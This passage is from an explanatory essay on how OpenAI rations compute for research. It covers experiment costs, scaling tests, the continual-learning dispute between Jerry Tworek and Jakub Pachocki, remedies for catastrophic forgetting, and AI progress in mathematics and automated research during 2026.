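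Developers rely on small tests because they can afford to train their largest models only once, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes. But small tests can mislead. In one experiment in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters learned more from 36 passes through the same text than from 24, while a model with 80 million parameters did better with 24. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares methods of predicting results at 20 times the compute of the test runs, and finds that no single method is best for both language models and models that link text with images.

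### What a training run costs

A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the run performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take 83 hours.

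| Parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | $170 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 4,100 | $8,200 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 408,000 | $0.8 million |

Training compute rises faster than model size because a larger model also needs more text. A model ten times the size, trained on ten times as many tokens, takes a hundred times as much compute.

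Real runs often take more GPU time than this estimate. In *LinMix* (2026), a paper on how to choose a mixture of training texts, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours, compared with 133 under the rule and the assumed speed. The code had no special optimisations. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training reaches only 15–35% of a chip's peak speed.

A project also needs many runs. *LinMix* took about 51,000 GPU-hours in total, 30 times as much as one run of its largest model, and a third of the total went on preliminary work and failed jobs. The invented project below assumes the same proportion, adding 50% to the compute for its successful runs.

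| Stage (invented) | Successful runs | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters: two methods, five settings, three repeats | 30 | 3,750 | $7,500 |
| 7 billion: two methods, three repeats | 6 | 36,750 | $73,500 |
| 70 billion: one run of each method | 2 | 1.2 million | $2.5 million |

With a grant of 10,000 chip-hours, the researcher could finish the smallest stage and then train one model with 7 billion parameters. That would leave no compute to train a second model with the old method, so the researcher would have nothing to compare the result with.

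Even the largest stage is small for OpenAI. If the company had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it could finish that stage in about 43 minutes by using all of them. But 70 billion parameters is far below the scale of OpenAI's biggest models. If GPT-4.5 took 60,000 chips for 120 days, its training used 173 million chip-hours, over 400 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter run. Testing an idea at a tenth of GPT-4.5's scale would cost about $35 million a run, and OpenAI's entire R&D compute budget for 2024 would have paid for fewer than 150 such runs.

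So OpenAI has a good reason to ration large tests but saves little compute by refusing small ones. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports the same imbalance in the development of Moshi, a speech model. 42% of the runs took less than one GPU-day each and added almost nothing to the total, while 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more to test

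During reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, which takes a lot of compute and uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches at most about 20% of the chips' peak speed. Researchers also have fewer reliable rules for choosing settings, so they must run more tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of mathematics problems that the model solved, and fitted this curve:

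share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before training, A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

An invented example shows how a small test can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. Two methods both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. The fast one has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 61% but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 30% to 28%. The slow method overtakes it at about 3,500 GPU-hours and leads by 53% to 47% at 16,000.

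Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this kind, in which methods that looked better with little compute did worse with a lot. They first tested changes for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, since some made training unstable beyond that point. They then ran their combined method for 16,000 GPU-hours, removing one component in each run, and used the first 8,000 to predict the rest. Finally, they trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the result closely matched a prediction from the first 50,000. When making predictions, they usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run because including them made the fit less stable.

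Later tests need less compute because of this study, since researchers can now stop a run early and extrapolate. The study also suggests a minimum amount of compute for work of this kind. A grant of 1,500 GPU-hours would be enough for several complete pre-training experiments on a small model, but a study like this one would use it up just as the useful measurements began.

Unstable training runs increase the compute needed to test an idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the open language model of the same name, reports that the team lost at least one day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability. The team later continued its best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

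### Why continual learning costs more to test

To test continual learning, a researcher has to train a model on several bodies of text in sequence and check after each one whether the model still remembers all the earlier ones. Forgetting may become serious only after many steps, and the order of the texts may affect the result, so the researcher has to repeat long sequences in different orders.

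The method a new idea is compared with can take more compute than the idea itself. Suppose a new method trains a model with 1 billion parameters on ten batches of 20 billion tokens, one after another. At 83 chip-hours a batch, that takes 830 chip-hours. The obvious alternative is to retrain a model from scratch on all the data so far each time a batch arrives. That takes 55 batches' worth of training (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 10), or about 4,600 chip-hours. Running both methods three times would take over 16,000 chip-hours, compared with 500 for three runs of an ordinary comparison of two methods at this size.

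### Have past advances needed large experiments?

Many new ideas have not taken much compute to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two prominent open models and adds up the compute in the experiments that introduced them. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett estimates that training all the models in the paper that introduced the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations, which one modern chip could do in 28 hours at the speed assumed above.

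But the requirements are rising quickly. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 operations, or nearly 700,000 chip-hours. Barnett's figures also leave out unpublished failures, and many of the original papers did not test their ideas at scale. Ideas that developers dropped because they did badly in small tests could not have been included.

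One study estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested many of the best-known improvements on small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. They suggest that most of the remainder comes from a few changes that help more as compute increases. If so, tests on small models can understate how much an idea would help at larger scale.

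The Transformer is their main example. In their experiments, the older design it replaced needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolate that the advantage had grown to about 350-fold by the scale of 2023, but this figure is uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million parameters. An eightfold gain is still easy to detect, so small experiments could have shown that the Transformer was promising, but not how large its advantage would become.

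Gundlach and colleagues say some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Such a method would fail every small-scale test, so a researcher who proposed it would have no evidence to show OpenAI's leaders.

Gains can also shrink as models grow. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimiser on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Yet *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that three such optimisers kept their advantage up to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With less suitable settings, the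 speedup from one of them fell below 1.1 times. A researcher whose gain shrinks therefore needs more compute to find out whether the idea or the settings are at fault.

Some questions about data take little compute to test. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained small models with combinations of methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations each, which would take one chip about seven hours at the speed assumed above. They warn that tests this small miss improvements that matter mainly at larger scale, including those that keep big training runs stable.

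### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

A laboratory short of compute could hire more researchers to choose and design its experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well this works, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts between researchers and compute when their relative prices change. An elasticity near 0 means that a company needs the two in fixed proportions, while one well above 1 means that they can readily replace each other.

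The elasticity was 2.58 for total research compute and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support. More staff could therefore make up for a lack of compute if small experiments are good enough, but hardly at all if experiments must grow with the largest models.

The data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, which largely fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. They and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues have since called the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

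Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare the teams' progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki could ask OpenAI's research managers this during their regular project reviews.

### Sutskever's case for the smaller laboratory

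Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks a company can do important research with far less compute than OpenAI has. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current AI boom, was built on two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. He accepted that building the best possible system takes much more compute, but doubted that researchers need that much to prove an idea.

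SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. Sutskever said those companies spend much of their money on inference and on staff who sell and improve products. He said the money left for research "becomes fragmented" because it is divided among many projects and types of model.

Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer without the compute to test them at scale. He cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that what matters is how a company uses its compute.

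Rough arithmetic supports him. If SSI spent $1 billion a year on chips and divided it equally among 50 ideas, each would get $20 million. If OpenAI divided $5–6 billion equally among the roughly 300 projects in its leaders' spreadsheet, each would get $17–20 million. An equal split leaves out OpenAI's biggest advantage, which is that it can spend hundreds of millions on a single project. But a researcher with an idea near the bottom of OpenAI's list might well get more compute at SSI.

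The comparison has become less favourable to SSI since then. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and somewhat more than half goes to experiments, 300 projects will get an average of around $90 million each. Sutskever also has an interest in persuading investors and recruits that his company has enough compute.

### Which refused projects could go elsewhere

Ideas that show their value in models with up to 7 billion parameters could be tested almost anywhere. They include many new optimisers, changes to a model's design, and ways of selecting training data. Taking the hypothetical project above up to that size would cost about $81,000, which a university group or a small start-up could raise. Such groups could also afford a first demonstration of continual learning, though a convincing one would cost more.

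Developing new reinforcement learning methods takes more money than most academic researchers have. They can start from a model that another company has released, so they don't have to pay for pre-training. But a programme like that of Khatri and colleagues would still cost at least $800,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Khatri and colleagues say that dependence on large experiments already "sidelines most of the academic community". A start-up such as Jerry Tworek's Core Automation could plausibly afford such a programme.

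Testing a technique for running the same calculations faster often takes little compute in total, because the researcher does not have to train a whole model. But some of these tests need thousands of chips at once, and a small laboratory may find it difficult to rent that many for a few hours.

Only a few companies could test an idea whose benefits appear near the scale of the largest models. If OpenAI turns it down, the researcher has to persuade Google, Anthropic or another company with a similar supply of chips, and these companies face much the same competitive pressure. Some projects could only be done at OpenAI because they depend on its unreleased models or on watching how ChatGPT's users respond to a model that keeps learning.

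## Continual learning and the bet on language models

The Financial Times report gives a scientific reason for only one of the refusals. Jerry Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, so that a model could keep learning without forgetting what it knew. According to the text in The Irish Times, people close to him said the leadership rejected his appeals for staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought the architecture behind OpenAI's language models was more promising.

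Tworek's proposal is not public. Outsiders don't know how he meant to make a model keep learning, how many people and chips he asked for, whether he had results from small experiments, or whether anyone offered him a smaller grant. The size of the request matters because 50,000 GPUs would be much harder to justify than 50.

It is also unclear whether Tworek wanted OpenAI's existing language models to keep learning or wanted to replace the Transformer, the design those models share. Both would be exploratory research, but only the first would be on the main line. The Decoder reported that after he left, Tworek named both continual learning and new architectures as directions he might pursue. Pachocki's defence of the existing architecture suggests that the proposal involved a different one, but that is a guess.

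Either way, the reported objection had nothing to do with ChatGPT's users. Tworek's case is much stronger evidence for the critics' claim that OpenAI's exploratory research stays close to a single design than for the claim that a chatbot crowded out long-term research. The Sora team, by contrast, felt that OpenAI neglected its work because that work was less relevant to ChatGPT.

### Why a released model stops learning

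A model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after its release. If a user corrects ChatGPT, the correction can affect the rest of that conversation, because the model's input for each reply includes the earlier text. A new conversation starts from the same weights, so the correction is lost unless another part of the system has saved it.

The model can be corrected by further training, but training on new material can overwrite old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even in a toy model with only two weights, which multiplies each of its two inputs by its own weight and adds the results.

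| Weights | Old task: inputs 1 and 1, right answer 2 | New task: inputs 1 and 0, right answer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, before the new training | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1, after training on the new task only | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and −1, after training on both tasks | 2 | 3 |

Training on the new task changes only the first weight, because the second input is 0. The model now gets the new task right and the old one wrong. Other weight values would solve both tasks, but the new training didn't penalise errors on the old one. A language model has billions of weights and uses many of them for many abilities at once, so training it on something new can damage its existing abilities in the same way.

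### Changing the weights without losing the old abilities

The last row of the table shows the oldest remedy, mixing old data in with the new. It works, but the developer has to keep paying to train on material the model already knows. OpenAI does something like this whenever it trains a new model. In that sense it already practices continual learning, in steps of several months, with its staff choosing the data for each step.

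Another remedy limits which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large table of memory slots and let training change only the slots that a new fact activated much more strongly than ordinary text did. After the model was taught new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with a common method that trains a small add-on, and by only 11% with the memory slots. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

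Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained on a new task with reinforcement learning lost less of their old abilities than models trained on supplied answers, for similar gains on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, so its behaviour tends to stay closer to what it was before. This supports Pachocki's side, because OpenAI's main line of work already uses a lot of reinforcement learning.

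A model can also generate its own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model turn a passage into study notes and then trained it on those notes. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without access to the text, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as they trained it on more passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse.

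Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic than these results suggest. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly resets some of a network's least-used units. Sutton and his co-authors designed it mainly to fix a related fault, in which a network loses the ability to learn anything new after long training. Nobody can know without a large experiment whether the same ideas cure forgetting in a model the size of OpenAI's.

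### Keeping notes

The alternative is to leave the weights alone and store what the model learns as text. Suppose a company has an AI agent keep its accounts. In the first week, the agent gets a quarterly report wrong because it assumes the company's financial year starts in January instead of April, and someone corrects it.

The agent can write down the correction and read the note before every later task. If the record of its week is too long to read at once, software can have the model compress 400,000 tokens of work into a 4,000-token summary, a step known as compaction. The April date is then kept only if the model includes it in the summary. The agent can also store everything in an external memory and search it when a task seems to require it, which works as long as the agent runs the search.

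At first, using a note takes less computation than training the model on the same lesson. Reading takes about two operations per weight for each token and training takes about six, by the estimate used earlier for training runs. A 50-token note therefore takes 100 operations per weight each time the agent reads it. If training needs 200 differently worded examples of the same length to teach the lesson reliably, it takes 60,000 operations per weight, which is enough for the agent to read its note before 600 tasks.

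After 2,000 such lessons, however, the notes would fill 100,000 tokens. Reading them all would take 200,000 operations per weight before every task, over three times the computation needed to train in one lesson permanently. Storing part of the calculation for reuse can reduce this a good deal, and so can search, but with search the agent depends on finding the right notes.

*CORE* (2026) shows how quickly a model can improve by something like note-taking. The method draws "insights" from the model's past attempts at a task and tests each one before keeping it. On four kinds of puzzle, with ten training examples, average accuracy on new puzzles rose from 44.5% to 71.2% after 350 attempts, including those used to test the insights. None of the competing methods did as well at any point in 4,000 attempts. The largest relative gain was 159%, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs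 between pegs.

Over the next 1,750 attempts, though, average accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 71.7%. The model may have already written down everything useful it could about these puzzles, or it may have reached the limit of what it could do with good advice. Either explanation would matter for the dispute at OpenAI, since a worker in a demanding job is expected to keep improving for years. But puzzles are a narrow test, and a job may give a model far more to write down.

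Notes are also more practical for a company with a billion users. One copy of a model's weights can serve many people at once, with each person's notes supplied as text. If each user had their own version of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, OpenAI would have to store a terabyte per user. An add-on of 100 million weights would still take 100 megabytes per user, or 100 petabytes for a billion users, and the chips would have to load the right add-on for every request. Mistakes are also much easier to fix in notes, which a person can read and delete, than in weights.

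Some start-ups think updating a model's weights is worth the difficulty. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, giving the model the kind of knowledge of a company that an employee gains over several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. They imagine everyone having a model that is always training. Such a model is easier to sell to companies that would each pay for their own than to ChatGPT's users, most of whom pay nothing.

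### What Tworek and OpenAI's leaders disagree about

Tworek said on the Unsupervised Learning podcast that when a model fails at a problem, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly", because the model has no good way to update its internal knowledge. He would not call a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He considers human learning robust, but called the training of AI models a "fundamentally fragile process".

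He had told Core Memory that people learn while they do everything else, not in a separate learning mode. He once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but The Decoder reported that he now thinks AGI will also require continual learning and the ability to perceive images and sound. He still expected AGI by about 2029, so he evidently thinks researchers could solve continual learning within a few years if somebody funded the work.

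Pachocki went on the same podcast on 9 April 2026 (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026). When the interviewer mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to work on continual learning, Pachocki said he was a little confused by that movement, because continual learning is "really the thing that we're building". Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning* includes the transcript.

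He was referring to in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples or instructions in its input. OpenAI reported this ability in its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Pachocki said this ability had driven the company's enthusiasm for scaling the GPT models, and that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve it. He considers in-context learning far more data-efficient than reinforcement learning and expects it to improve a lot. He thinks scaling existing methods has brought the most progress on continual learning so far, though he granted that more ideas and steps are needed.

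Both men want models that keep learning, and Pachocki's answer makes their disagreement look narrower than the word "stand-off" suggests. But in-context learning provides only part of what Tworek was asking for. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model forgets nothing it knew before. However, the new knowledge lasts only as long as the text is in the model's context, so something else has to store and retrieve it.

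Pachocki also said that OpenAI sets aside a large block of compute for the methods it considers most scalable, a rule that would count against a project like Tworek's. To set priorities, its leaders look at experimental evidence and then ask whether they understand the method, expect it to scale, and can build on it later. A new way of updating weights would probably do badly on the question of scaling, because showing that a method scales takes large experiments.

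He acknowledged, as the critics would, that the reserved block isn't always the most efficient use of the chips, since a little of that compute could speed up many other things. He argued for keeping it anyway because the company would otherwise spread its compute across interesting projects and never do the most important ones. This is a reasonable argument for protecting the block, but a weaker one for refusing any particular small request, unless granting one would force OpenAI to grant many more.

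In the same interview, Pachocki said most of OpenAI's research is aimed beyond the chatbot and has increasingly "decoupled" from short-term product strategy, which complicates the claim that ChatGPT sets the research agenda. He also said that research leaders normally try not to worry much about the immediate quality of their models, but that this had changed because the models were about to drive much of the company's own research. Researchers whose ideas take a long time to develop may find this focus on immediate quality no easier to accept than pressure from a product team.

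Mark Chen doubts that continual learning depends on one particular discovery. When Latent Space asked him in June 2026 whether AGI still needed two or three breakthroughs such as continual learning, he questioned whether it was "a basic primitive that you have to unlock". He said there were many techniques and many "shots on goal", and that he was pretty sure it would work. He had acknowledged the gap earlier in the same conversation, when he said that learning lessons from one task and applying them to the next comes naturally to people, and that many researchers are still working towards it.

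Chen prefers compaction partly for engineering reasons. The standard way to let a model learn over a long period is to enlarge its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. He called the parts needed for this "brutally difficult and expensive" and said compaction offers a shortcut.

Greg Brockman went further in September, telling Stratechery that whether memory has to be in the weights, and even whether the system is a Transformer, is a detail so long as the system learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He said that two years earlier, people at OpenAI would have insisted on extremely long contexts, but a scratchpad with shorter contexts had turned out to go "unreasonably far". He left open the possibility that something better might replace it.

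The mechanism matters a great deal for dividing compute, though Brockman is surely right that it doesn't matter to users. OpenAI can improve note-taking with the models, staff and training methods it already has, while a model whose weights keep changing would need new training methods, a different way of serving users, and safety tests that don't assume the model stays the same after release. OpenAI was right to save the chips if notes are good enough, but if they stop helping after a while, as they seemed to in the puzzle experiments, the company will need research that it turned down.

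Notes can also go out of date, as OpenAI found with the old instructions that made Astra perform worse. A better model may need different advice, or none, so a company that has collected thousands of lessons will have to keep checking whether each one still helps.

The two sides could settle much of this with an experiment. Researchers would give one agent six months of notes on a job and train another on the same experience by changing its weights, then compare both with a fresh copy of the model on new tasks. OpenAI is well placed to run this test and may have done so, but it has not published a result.

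### What Tworek did next

Tworek founded Core Automation within weeks of leaving OpenAI. The company initially sought between $500 million and $1 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. He wants models that need 100 times less data and learn continually from experience. The company's long-term plans also include "self-replicating factories" and terraforming planets, so those plans are a poor guide to what he proposed at OpenAI.

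An August filing with the US securities regulator showed Core Automation seeking up to $500 million, Axios (2026) reported. The company had hired from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In May it had no publicly available product, according to Sacra. Reports on the company up to August cover its goals, hiring and fundraising but mention no experimental results, so they offer no evidence yet on whether Pachocki misjudged the idea.

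If Core Automation raised $500 million and spent half of it renting chips at $2 an hour, it could buy 125 million chip-hours. That would cover about 300 training runs of the 70-billion-parameter size described earlier, but not a single run as large as the one estimated for GPT-4.5. The company could find out whether a new learning method works in a fairly large model, but it would struggle to show that the method still works at the scale of OpenAI's best models.

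Core Automation also shares one of OpenAI's main bets, automating AI research. The Decoder reported that the company aims to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", beginning with its own research. According to Sacra, its agents carry out tasks, people review what worked, and the company uses the lessons to build the next generation of systems. Those first agents are presumably language models, unless the company already has something better. Tworek may therefore need language models to succeed before he can replace them.

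Other startups are pursuing ideas similar to Tworek's. Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs is working on models that learn as they go, according to Fortune (2026), and Hooker argued in February that the gains from ever-larger models were running out. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn from much less data. Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. OpenAI's refusal hasn't stopped research on continual learning, and investors' enthusiasm for it probably made it easier for Tworek to leave. OpenAI risks one of these companies making a discovery first.

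### The theorems of 2026

Pachocki's case depends on the claim that the existing architecture could still improve a great deal. The results of 2026 support him strongly, and some of the evidence was available when he spoke in April. Mathematicians had published a set of problems from their own unpublished work, and staff tried them on a model that OpenAI was still training. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said the model took about an hour to find ideas that he would have been proud to reach in a week or two.

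In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements have substantially more pairs than the conjecture allows. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

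On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). It made progress on about 9% of them, a very high rate for open research problems, and no progress on the remaining 3,600 or so.

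Later that month OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions with up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Computer scientists had assumed that the time any method takes must grow exponentially with *n*, and had used the assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI also released a computer-checked version of the proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

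The November result concerned VP ≠ VNP, a statement about algebra that had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. The permanent adds up a set of products, while the determinant adds some of those products and subtracts the others. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the AI-written proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent. Fortnow called the result, for now, the year's most important in computational complexity.

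By November 2026, these proofs had shown that language models were far from the limit of their reasoning in January. None of them contradicts Tworek, who said current architectures could still improve but had limits.

The proofs are also in mathematics, the field that suits the main line best. Chen told Latent Space that reinforcement learning works well where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, and has much more trouble in areas like creative writing, where two experts can disagree. Pachocki said OpenAI had used mathematics as a guiding target for its reasoning models because progress is easy to measure. He expects some of the models' skill at mathematics to carry over to AI research.

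Finding a proof is also little evidence that a model can learn continually. A model can find one in a single long session, with all its earlier work available, and the proof is still valid if the model then forgets everything. The accounting agent's tasks may each be easy, but it has to improve at them between June and December.

### Why the results cannot settle the quarrel

These successes came from work that OpenAI funded. Most of the work it refused didn't happen, so no comparable list exists for it. A company would have the same theorems to show at the end of the year whether it had turned down a brilliant proposal on continual learning or a hopeless one.

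The results also reflect the main line as a whole, while the dispute was about a marginal share of its compute. If Tworek had received 1% of OpenAI's R&D compute, the main line would have kept almost everything it had. It seems unlikely that the unit distance disproof depended on that 1%, though nobody can check. The leaders have a good case that language models deserved most of the chips, but the theorems can't show that the marginal share was also better used on language models.

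Anthropic's results further weaken the link to OpenAI's choices. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that on 16 October one of the company's internal Claude models found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI released its refutation ten days later. Anthropic also released a proof of VP ≠ VNP before OpenAI did, as Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). OpenAI's particular way of dividing compute was therefore not necessary for either result.

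But Anthropic also concentrates on language models, perhaps more than OpenAI does. The two companies reached the same theorems within days of each other, which is good evidence for the general bet on language models. This timing doesn't show whether a laboratory with more varied research would have reached them later, or at all.

### Progress towards an automated researcher

Mathematics is a stand-in for the work OpenAI most wants to automate, its own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Depending on the task, the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

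Here "research" means the everyday work of a laboratory that develops language models. Most of it belongs to the main line, and much of it is closer to engineering than to looking for new ideas. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they choose harder ones as the agents improve, the figures understate the progress.

The agents' success rate doubled in just seven months, from about 0.3 successes for every failure in March to about 0.85 in October. If that ratio keeps growing at the same pace, they will complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028, the date OpenAI has set for an automated researcher. But Pachocki distinguishes a research intern from a full researcher by how long the system can work alone and how exactly someone has to specify the task. A real project contains many tasks of a few hours each, and an agent that succeeds at 92% of them would get through 20 in a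 row only 19% of the time.

Tworek's complaint was about what happens after an agent fails. If the agent can recognise the failure and try something different, three independent attempts at today's 46% success rate would give it an 84% chance of finishing the task. If it failed because it lacks some knowledge or skill, the second and third attempts will probably fail too. Pachocki also thinks longer projects depend on models recognising whether they are making progress. He expects better versions of current models to manage this, while Tworek thinks models must be able to change what they know.

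Some evidence suggests that agents can already do exploratory research when the goal is clear. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents at Anthropic that propose ideas, run experiments and try again. The agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem before the company disbanded it, and Jan Leike, who co-led that team, is a co-author of the Anthropic paper.
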